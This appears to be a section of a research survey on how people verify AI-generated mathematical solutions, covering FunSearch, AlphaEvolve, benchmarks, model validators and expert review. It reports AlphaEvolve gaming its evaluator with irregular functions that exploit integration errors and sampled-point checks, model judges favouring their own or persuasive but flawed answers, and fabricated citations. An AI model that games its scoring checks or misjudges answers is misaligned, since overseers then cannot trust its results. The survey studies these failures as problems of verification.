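Researchers tested the probes and activation directions described here on school and competition problems, standard coding exercises and general knowledge questions, all with known answers. They did not test any of them on solutions that were new to mathematics or programming. Even a method that did well on these tests might not work on research problems, where few checked solutions are available for training a new probe.

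In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, predictors trained on 500 examples were less well calibrated on new datasets. Their average calibration error was about 0.19 on the dataset they were trained on and about 0.27 on a different dataset from the same field, such as another set of mathematics problems. Between fields, such as factual recall and mathematics, the method gave no consistent benefit over ordinary probes. These figures measure calibration, so the predictors may have ranked answers better than the errors suggest.

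Miao and Ungar found better transfer for a model's stated confidence. A steering pattern taken from MATH problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and other questions. It could move Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between 3.6% and 76.2%. This shows that the model expresses confidence in a similar way across subjects, but not that an estimate of correctness learned in one subject works in another.

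Comparing many attempts at the same problem would test the correctness hypothesis more directly. The problem is equally familiar in every attempt, so its familiarity cannot explain why right solutions get higher confidence than wrong ones, although some solutions may use more familiar methods than others. Miao and Ungar already had 50 attempts at each question and could make this comparison with a probe that reads the activations at the end of each attempt. This comparison is harder on an open problem, because at least one attempt has to succeed and someone has to be able to identify it.

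## New constructions found by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A search system doesn't need a language model's confidence when a program can score every attempt at a problem. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve both work this way. The model writes programs that build mathematical objects, such as sets of points, and a program called the evaluator scores each object. The highest-scoring programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. Both systems have built objects that are better than the best ones mathematicians had published.

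### Keeping programs by their score

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch's loop:

- A person writes the evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial.
- FunSearch picks two programs from its collection, shows them to the model with the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version.
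- The evaluator runs the new program and scores what it builds. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, take too long or build something invalid.
- The remaining programs join the collection, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch divides its collection of programs into separate "islands" to stop one mediocre idea from taking over. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island.

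Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on all test inputs. It then chooses group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If $T$ were 10, a group scoring 512 would be about 3.3 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 500. Within the chosen group, shorter programs have a better chance.

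This rule uses only a program's score and length, not the likelihood the model assigned to it or any confidence the model stated. Likelihood does affect which programs the model proposes, because a model rarely writes a program to which it assigns a very low probability.

### A cap set in eight dimensions

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, using addition modulo 3 (so 1 + 2 = 0). This means that no three of them lie on a line. Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set in each dimension, but they know its exact size only up to dimension six.

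Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not ask the model to list vectors. They fixed a simple procedure and had the model write one part of it, a function that gives every vector a priority. The procedure goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. In two dimensions there are nine vectors. If they all have the same priority and the procedure takes them in counting order, it does the following:

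| Vector | Would complete a line with | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | – | Add |
| 01 | – | Add |
| 02 | 00 and 01 | Skip |
| 10 | – | Add |
| 11 | – | Add |
| 12 | 10 and 11 | Skip |
| 20 | 00 and 10 | Skip |
| 21 | 01 and 11 | Skip |
| 22 | 00 and 11 | Skip |

The result is a cap set of four vectors, the maximum in two dimensions. Any order would have given four here, but in higher dimensions the order affects the size. The procedure never breaks the rule, so a bad priority function produces a cap set that is small but still valid.

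In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 vectors. No one had found a cap set this large before, so the model could not have copied the answer. A computer can check the result exactly and quickly. For each of the 130,816 pairs of vectors in the set, exactly one other vector would complete a line, and the computer only has to confirm that none of these vectors is in the set.

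Only four of 140 runs found a set of size 512. The size of each set immediately showed which runs had succeeded. If a person had to judge each result by reading it, a 3% success rate would be a serious problem.

On a related problem, the researchers also noticed that a successful program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric objects, which helped raise the best known lower limit on how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If their size in dimension $n$ grows roughly like $C^n$, the lower limit on $C$ rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The upper limit is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

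### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of code, while FunSearch changes a single function. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the model, compared with millions for FunSearch. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each program is a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds.

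Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert in the relevant area might have got any one of these results in a few months.

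These counts are rough, because one problem can cover many cases. One of the 67 problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve improved the answer only in dimension 11, from 592 to 593. The 36 matches are also weak evidence that AlphaEvolve can find novel solutions, because some of the problems had known solutions. On one classical inequality, the model proposed the function known to be best within its first few attempts, and Georgiev and colleagues think it recognized the problem.

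Difference bases provide a clearer case of a new construction. A difference base for $n$ is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference base for 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by $n$, as small as possible. In this example the ratio is 16/6, or about 2.667. The best previously published set had 128 numbers for $n = 6166$, a ratio of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve found one with a ratio of 2.6390, but only after the researchers gave it code for a known family of such sets.

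AlphaEvolve does not need a model whose ideas are usually good. In some experiments, occasionally using a cheaper model as well gave better results than using only the most capable one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were worse on the whole but added variety. This works because the evaluator can reject bad ideas with little computation, so it depends on the evaluator being correct.

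### How searches exploited the evaluator

The first problem the team attempted was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in these estimates to get an impossibly high score.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

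$$f(x) = -\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is zero at all eleven points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between. Georgiev and colleagues list this kind of check, a condition on a whole range tested only at selected points, among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. Another was an evaluator that relied on answers from a cheap language model.

Such loopholes are more dangerous in evolutionary search than in repeated sampling. When a system samples programs until one passes, as in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, a wrong program gets through by chance. In AlphaEvolve, a program that exploits a loophole gets a high score, and the model then uses it as a starting point for similar programs.

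In the overlap problem, the researchers could tell something was wrong because mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411. On other problems, the proven limit is far from the best known result. For the touching spheres problem in dimension 11, the limit is 868, so a faulty evaluator could report 600 spheres without contradicting any theorem.

To close the loopholes, the team later restricted AlphaEvolve to step functions with steps of fixed width in similar problems. For another problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. Georgiev and colleagues say setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

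Rounding causes a milder problem even when it isn't exploited. In the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve's arrangement had tiny overlaps, which the evaluator added up. If the total was small enough, the team could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. The team also reported new spherical designs, which are sets of points over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. It accepted a set if the error was below $10^{-8}$, but left the proof that an exact design exists nearby to future work.

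### Checking a general claim on a few cases

Mathematicians often want a construction that works in every case, but an evaluator can test only finitely many cases. In AlphaEvolve's "generalizer mode", the model writes a single program to handle every size of the problem, and the evaluator tests it on a selection of sizes.

Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces where arithmetic is modulo a prime. When a program did well on many primes, they asked Deep Think, another Google system, to derive a formula for the size of the sets and prove it. If the formula matched the computed sizes for several primes, they had more confidence in the proof. In one three-dimensional case, they also used AlphaProof to translate the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes,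 and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked that proof by hand.

Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, face the same difficulty with qtBench, a collection of 29 open problems and one solved problem. Many of these ask for a rule that explains the coefficients of a family of polynomials. In a simple example, the polynomial for size three is

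$$1 + 2q + q^2 + q^3$$

and there are five lattice paths to explain it. The rule has to give one path the value 0, two paths the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. Measuring the area between each path and the diagonal does this, and it works for every size. But a program could also assign the values arbitrarily, and it would reproduce the polynomial exactly without explaining anything.

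For this reason, a rule has to do more than pass qtBench's checker. A language model then judges whether the rule is natural, and an expert has to review it. Even a Lean proof that the rule works for every size would not show whether it explains the coefficients. OpenAI's researchers have obtained proposed solutions to several of the problems, but these still need verification.

### Later results with the same method

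In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", which roughly measures how complex the structure between them is. Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting program had about 50 lines but shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of two. When the mathematicians studied these cases, they found that the permutations formed high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had noticed in about 50 years. They published the result in January 2026.

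The evaluator scored the d-invariant and did not test for cubes, so the most interesting discovery came from people reading the program. During the search, the model described one of its own ideas as "something truly outlandish". Such remarks do not affect whether AlphaEvolve keeps a program.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, developed outside Google, that is similar to AlphaEvolve and matched or beat its reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

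### HorizonMath and matching digits

HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 113 problems. Most ask for an exact formula, and the evaluator compares the formula's value with a known numerical value to up to 20 digits. One asks for a formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. The prompt shows at most five significant figures, to discourage models from adjusting a formula until it fits. Other problems ask for an object that beats the best published one, or for an object that nobody has found.

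Most leading models solve fewer than 10% of the problems, or at most 11. Wang and colleagues also report six new solutions, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol, that settle an open question or improve on a published result.

A numerical match is stronger evidence when it covers more digits. If a trillion ($10^{12}$) wrong formulas had values spread evenly between 1 and 2, about ten million of them would fall within a range of width $10^{-5}$ around the right value, but the chance that any would fall within a range of width $10^{-20}$ is about one in a hundred million. A 20-digit match is therefore very unlikely to be luck. For some problems, though, fewer than 20 digits of the right value are available, and the evaluator compares only those.

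Even a long match can mislead when there is a mathematical reason for two numbers to be close. For example,

$$\frac{\ln(640320^3 + 744)}{\sqrt{163}}$$

agrees with π to 30 decimal places but is not equal to it. It would pass a 20-digit test, and it uses only operations that HorizonMath allows. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat formulas that pass as "high-confidence conjectures until proven".

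The other two kinds of problem have exact checks. If a program confirms that an object has every required property, the object is a solution. It may not be new, though, because the benchmark's compilers may have missed a paper. In that case, a model can beat the benchmark's "best published result" without beating the best result in the literature.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, runs a similar benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. It chose 50 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each with its own verifier program. Contributors are asked for test cases along with each verifier, according to a call on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. Wang and colleagues list only 14 problems, apparently from the pilot version, and note that some of those had already been solved and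 removed.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts at a problem, of up to a million output tokens each. A solution counts towards the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. This check is useful because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, some verifiers look for strong numerical evidence and don't require a full proof.

Verifiers can also miss correct solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". A mathematician who reviews only accepted solutions cannot catch these errors, because the missed solutions never reach them.

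Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer could run an evolutionary search against a verifier, which would test it for loopholes much more thoroughly than four attempts do.

### What a failed search shows

Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its 50 problems, or between five and 20, are unsolvable, meaning that the requested object does not exist. A verifier cannot show that an object does not exist, but a formal proof can. This is one reason Adamczewski and Bloom let models prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean.

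The unsolvable problems also limit how confident a model should be before it starts. If there is a 25% chance that the object doesn't exist, even the most capable model shouldn't be more than 75% confident of finding it.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no object exists when the search is more likely to find an object that does exist. If the chance that no object exists is again 25% before the search, a failure raises it to 27% when the search finds existing objects only 10% of the time, and to 77% when it finds them 90% of the time.

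AlphaEvolve's record on problems with known answers suggests that its failure to find a better construction is often weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that one inequality has examples with scores arbitrarily close to 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 in search mode and, with hints from the researchers, only about 1.533 in generalizer mode. On another problem, it found only poor constructions until the researchers told it that a better one was possible, without saying how to build it. It then improved at once and eventually equalled the best known result. On a third problem, a quick run reached 0.8962. After other researchers published a slightly better value, the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer and it reached 0.961.

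AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures. One is Crouzeix's conjecture that a certain constant for matrices is exactly 2. Mathematicians have proved that the constant lies between 2 and about 2.414, and AlphaEvolve found no example above 2. This result fits the conjecture, but the same result would be unsurprising if a counterexample existed and was hard to find.

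A failed search can be informative if it leads someone to an explanation. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants an inequality about polynomials held for, and they asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that would rule out all the others. It failed to rule out some of them. The researchers examined the polynomials it did find and discovered that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured that the inequality held for a wider range of constants, and another mathematician later proved the conjecture.

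## UQ and the screening of answers to unanswered questions

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a program to score every attempt, and for most open questions no such program exists. Nobody can write one to decide whether an informal proof is sound or whether an explanation answers the person who asked. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tried using language models as validators, so that people only have to read the answers the models accept. UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, together with a set of validators and a public website where people can review the accepted answers.

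### From three million posts to 500 questions

Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and used simple rules to reduce them to 33,916. They kept a question only if it was at least two years old, had no answers at all, and was among the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. They also removed questions with "why" in the title, since the answers are often a matter of opinion.

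Next, GPT-4o attempted each remaining question, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rated both the question and the attempt three times. A question was kept only if o4-mini rated it clear, answerable in principle and objective every time. On average, o4-mini also had to put the chance that the attempt was right at 40% or less, and the chance that experts could solve the problem at 70% or less. This left 7,685 questions. Because the filter used o4-mini's confidence, it removed questions on which GPT-4o gave a wrong answer that convinced o4-mini. UQ may therefore contain too few questions on which models make persuasive mistakes.

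Human reviewers chose the final 500 questions, mostly by taking those with the most votes on the larger sites. Of these, 308 (62%) come from the two main mathematics sites, including 200 from MathOverflow, which research mathematicians use. Another 74 (15%) come from Stack Overflow and two computer science sites. One MathOverflow question is whether the plane can be divided into two sets so that every disk of radius 1 lies half in each. The 500 also include requests for the title of a science fiction story that the user only partly remembers.

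An unanswered question is not always an open problem. Sometimes nobody who knew the answer saw the question, and a model may be able to find the answer in a textbook.

### Testing whether judging is easier than answering

UQ relies on the hypothesis that a model can judge answers to hard questions better than it can produce them. Testing this requires questions with known answers, so Nie and colleagues used 500 non-multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Several models answered them and then judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. From OpenAI's o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. The strongest of the three, o3, answered only 20% of the questions correctly but was right in 65% of its judgments.

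These two percentages are not comparable. When most answers are wrong, a judge can be right most of the time by rejecting everything. In the main test of the validators, about 65 of the 500 answers were correct (calculated from the reported figures). Rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate, while the best validator reached 85.4%. One has to look at right and wrong answers separately to find out whether the verdicts are informative.

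### Three stages and nine approvals

The main validator uses o3 as the judge and has three stages:

- A model reads only the answer and guesses what the question was. The judge compares this guess with the real question, which should catch answers that miss the point.
- The judge looks for factual errors, miscalculations and faulty logic.
- The judge works out at least part of its own solution, then decides whether the answer is completely correct. Its instructions tell it to reject partial answers and answers that only say the problem is open.

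At each stage, the judge reconsiders its verdict twice, and the answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable. An accepted answer has therefore received nine approvals.

One answer by o3 failed at the second stage. Its attempted proof of a result about all bounded continuous functions approximated them with functions that are zero outside a compact set. The judge gave the constant function 1 on the real line as a counterexample, because any such approximation is off by 1 somewhere. A human reviewer approved the judge's reasoning.

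If the nine verdicts were independent, the procedure would be very effective. A right answer with a 90% chance of approval each time would pass 39% of the time ($0.9^9$), and a wrong answer with a 60% chance would pass only 1% of the time ($0.6^9$). In practice, the verdicts are not independent, because a judge that misses an error once tends to miss it again.

The table compares this pipeline with simpler validators on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The share of right answers accepted is usually called recall. The paper does not report the share of wrong answers accepted, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

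| Validator | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, majority of three verdicts | 65% | 26% | 27% |
| o3, three unanimous verdicts | 25% | 9% | 29% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both accept | 25% | 6% | 40% |

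With the simple prompt, Claude accepted almost everything, and its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The o3 pipeline was three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Making the pipeline stricter did not reliably help. Requiring five favourable verdicts from the judge at each stage instead of three lowered recall to 25% and precision to 26%.

When treated as a two-valued confidence score, the o3 pipeline has an AUROC of about 0.62, while the majority of three verdicts has 0.69. The pipeline rejects most correct answers along with most wrong ones, and it doesn't distinguish among the answers it rejects. A pipeline like this can save reviewers' time, but it ranks the full set of answers poorly.

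The benefit of a strict validator depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose only 10 of 500 are right and the rates in the table still hold. The simple o3 prompt would pass about eight right answers and 220 wrong ones, while the strictest combination in the table would pass two or three right answers and 27 wrong ones. With the strictest combination, reviewers would read about 12 answers for each right one instead of 29, but they would miss most of the right answers. Nie and colleagues prefer strictness because expert time is scarce. That makes sense for a benchmark, but less so for someone hoping to find the one correct solution to an important problem.

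### What extra judges add

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

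These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, the same figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Repeated votes by one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of model judges, a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

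### Models' preference for their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models rated their own text above better text from another model. Without an answer key, this bias is hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality.

Using the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Nie and colleagues compared the share of answers that a judge accepted with the share that were right. With simple prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers much more than those of other models. OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers as well as their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's answers. The bias also affected rankings, and each of four models came first under at least one validator.

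Nie and colleagues report that the o3 pipeline largely removed the bias, but it still misjudged many answers. In the main test, it accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected 42 right ones. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, its acceptance rate of 14.3% was close to the true success rate of 12.9%. The pipeline may therefore be fair between models and still be wrong about most of the answers it accepts.

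*Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 study of self-preference on open-ended tasks, tried to reduce this bias by changing the style of responses and the data used in later training. For new solutions, a bigger concern may be that a model misses its own mistakes because it would make them again, and changing the style of an answer would not fix that.

### How many accepted answers were right

Nie and colleagues then ran the o3 pipeline on answers to UQ's own questions and asked experts, or the people who had posted the questions, to check some of the answers the pipeline accepted.

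| Model | Accepted by the validator (of 500) | Checked by people | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15.0%) | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5.0%) | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5.0%) | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 (2.2%) | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 (1.4%) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 (1.2%) | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accepted answers covered 144 questions. By September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer to ten, or 11%. The same validator had a precision of 31% on Humanity's Last Exam. Answers to UQ's questions are probably right less often to begin with, which would explain much of the difference. Nie and colleagues also note that showing an answer is wrong is easier than showing it is right, so the checked answers probably include too many wrong ones.

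Nobody systematically checked the rejected answers, so the validator's recall on UQ is unknown. If it accepted 34% of correct answers, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, it rejected about two correct answers for every correct one it accepted.

On 23 June 2026, the leaderboard on the UQ website still listed ten solved questions. GPT-5, which was not in the original table, had the most answers accepted by the validator, 88, but none had been confirmed. The validator has accepted answers faster than people have checked them, and the leaderboard does not show how many of the 88 anyone has reviewed, so some of them may be correct.

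### Disagreements over what counts as solved

The human verdicts are also less clear than they appear from the count. Nie and colleagues reproduce several answers in full. In one, o3 replied that "nobody knows" whether a certain search algorithm is always fast on a class of easy logic problems. The validator accepted this answer against its instructions, but the human reviewer marked it incorrect. In another, o3-pro said that the main part of a question about generalized algebraic numbers was open. The person who asked the question agreed, and Nie and colleagues counted the answer as correct, though borderline.

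One answer about mathematical logic failed because it cited a paper that does not exist. The validator missed the invented reference, which Nie and colleagues say was a common problem. The reviewer's comment does not say whether the mathematics was right. An answer that named a science fiction novel also counted as wrong because it made up some details, although the asker later accepted a human answer naming the same book.

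None of the four confirmed answers that Nie and colleagues reproduce is clearly a novel solution. In one, DeepSeek-R1 identified a probability distribution and cited a 2003 textbook on the subject. In another, o3-pro used more elementary methods to derive a value that the question had already stated. Both answers could be very useful to the people who asked, but they are weak evidence that a validator can recognize new mathematics.

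### Correct answers that contradict the judge

A new solution may conflict with what the judge treats as true. In UQ's second stage, the judge checks whether an answer's claims "align with established knowledge in the relevant domain", and in the third it compares the answer with its own solution. If the judge's solution is wrong, a correct answer will look like a mistake. The second stage offers some protection, because the judge is instructed to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure. Nie and colleagues did not measure how often validators rejected correct answers for this reason.

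*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges marking answers to factual questions tended to follow their own beliefs, even when told which answer to treat as correct. They became less accurate when researchers replaced the reference answer with one that contradicted their beliefs, but the problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with them. This suggests a real danger for UQ, whose judges have no reference answer and so have even less reason to abandon a mistaken belief.

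Different judges often reject the same right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared four judges on factual questions. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with only 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted it. Requiring several judges to agree would therefore remove many of the same right answers as a single judge, plus some others.

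A mathematical proof gives reasons that a judge can check, so it is more likely than a bare fact to persuade the judge. But Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found in *QEDBENCH* that some model judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes rewarded persuasive but logically unsound writing. A correct proof that contradicts such a judge's beliefs may therefore also need to be well written.

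### Model judges of advanced proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts grade proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems, then compared seven model judges with the experts. Several judges scored the proofs higher than the experts did. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

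Judges do better when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models could mark Olympiad proofs as well as the most capable ones if they had a reference solution. It cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the best models. New problems have no reference solution, so results from marking Olympiad proofs probably overstate how well cheap judges would do on research.

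Like UQ's validators, newer judges can be strict or lenient. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, while a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that the two models accepted contained faulty reasoning or structural problems, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 made relatively few such errors in its own proofs but often overlooked them in the proofs it judged. This counts against a simple version of UQ's hypothesis, because a model that can avoid an error may still fail to spot it.

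Checking a proof one step at a time may help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested this on 21 research-level proofs. Judges based on GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted some invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over minor points. A system that checked each step, then tried to confirm any flaw it found, caught all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. The result is promising, but with only ten invalid proofs in the sample, a system that normally misses a quarter of them would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

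*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) build larger test sets without asking experts to referee every proof. Both use papers whose authors later corrected an error, and test whether a model can find it. If a model reports a real error that the authors never noticed, the test counts it as a false alarm, so the model's precision may be better than it appears. *K2-Horizon* also reports that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, perhaps because both can involve only one or two symbols.

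*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which several reviews by models missed a fatal error. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and the coding system Codex reviewed it, after which OSVerify, a separate proof-checking system, found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The number of favourable reviews was a poor guide to the proof's correctness, probably because the reviewers were related models.

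An error does not always mean that the result is false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The judge in UQ's final stage is told to reject any answer that contains an error, so it would have rejected all eleven if it had spotted the mistakes and followed this instruction.

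## Expert review of AI proofs on Erdős problems and in First Proof

People, not UQ's validators, give the final verdict on a solution, and they can also be wrong, especially about whether it is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and partial results on eleven others. Paul Erdős was a 20th-century mathematician famous for the problems he posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists each of them as open or solved.

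The Decoder reported that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake.

In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report instead that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems, along with partial results on ten others. This was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved. But the solutions were correct, not new. If GPT-5 had given each of them a 95% chance of being correct, that confidence would have been justified, but it would not have been evidence of a discovery.

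### How Aletheia decides whether to answer

Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, checks its own work and sometimes returns no answer. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts, which all run on Google's Gemini Deep Think model:

- The Generator writes a candidate solution.
- The Verifier reads the solution and decides whether to approve it.
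- The Reviser tries to repair a solution that the Verifier has not approved.

Aletheia keeps working until its Verifier approves a solution or it reaches a preset limit on attempts. Approval is therefore a yes-or-no confidence score, and Aletheia abstains if it reaches the limit.

The team made verification a separate step because its models could find mistakes in a finished solution that they had missed while writing it. The team suggests that the models may miss these mistakes because training encourages guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

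Aletheia answered 29 of 30 Olympiad-style proof problems and scored 98.3% on those 29. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and solved roughly half, but more than 82% of the answers it gave were correct.

These figures may not apply to open problems. When correct drafts are rare, a larger share of the approved solutions are wrong, which is also why weak tests become less reliable on hard programming tasks. Revision makes the outcome less predictable, because the Reviser may correct an error or only make it harder to see.

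### From 700 open problems to five new solutions

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports how many solutions survived each stage of checking. The percentages in the last column are the Verifier's precision under three definitions of success.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 graded solutions |
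|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Solutions that passed the Verifier | 212 | – |
| Solutions that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The other 137 graded solutions had fundamental flaws, although the Verifier had approved them. The mathematicians graded about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question, and 40 for each new one. The 12 solutions missing from the third row were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

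The study gives no verdicts on the other 488 problems, so its figures do not show how many correct solutions the Verifier rejected. The first human graders may also have dropped some correct solutions, since most were not experts in the relevant fields and they worked quickly to reduce the list to 27 candidates for closer study.

Fifty solutions were valid proofs that did not answer the intended question. Most of these cases arose because a technical term had several meanings and Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site, so a better prompt might have prevented many of them. Other problem statements contained mistakes, sometimes in Erdős's own papers. For example, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem wrongly in the paper that the site quoted. Approving that solution was hardly an error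 in the Verifier's checking. The fairest measure of how well the Verifier recognizes valid proofs is 31.5%.

Eight of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these in published work and apparently worked out the other three by itself. One of the three answered a problem that two mathematicians had settled in a passing remark in 1981, seemingly without knowing that Erdős had asked about it. Another answered a problem nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test used to choose China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues found no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had taken these three solutions directly from the literature, but it could have absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

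Searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant took the team longer than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during this work, and the team still regards five as an upper limit. Only two of the five settle a whole problem, while the other three each answer one part of a problem.

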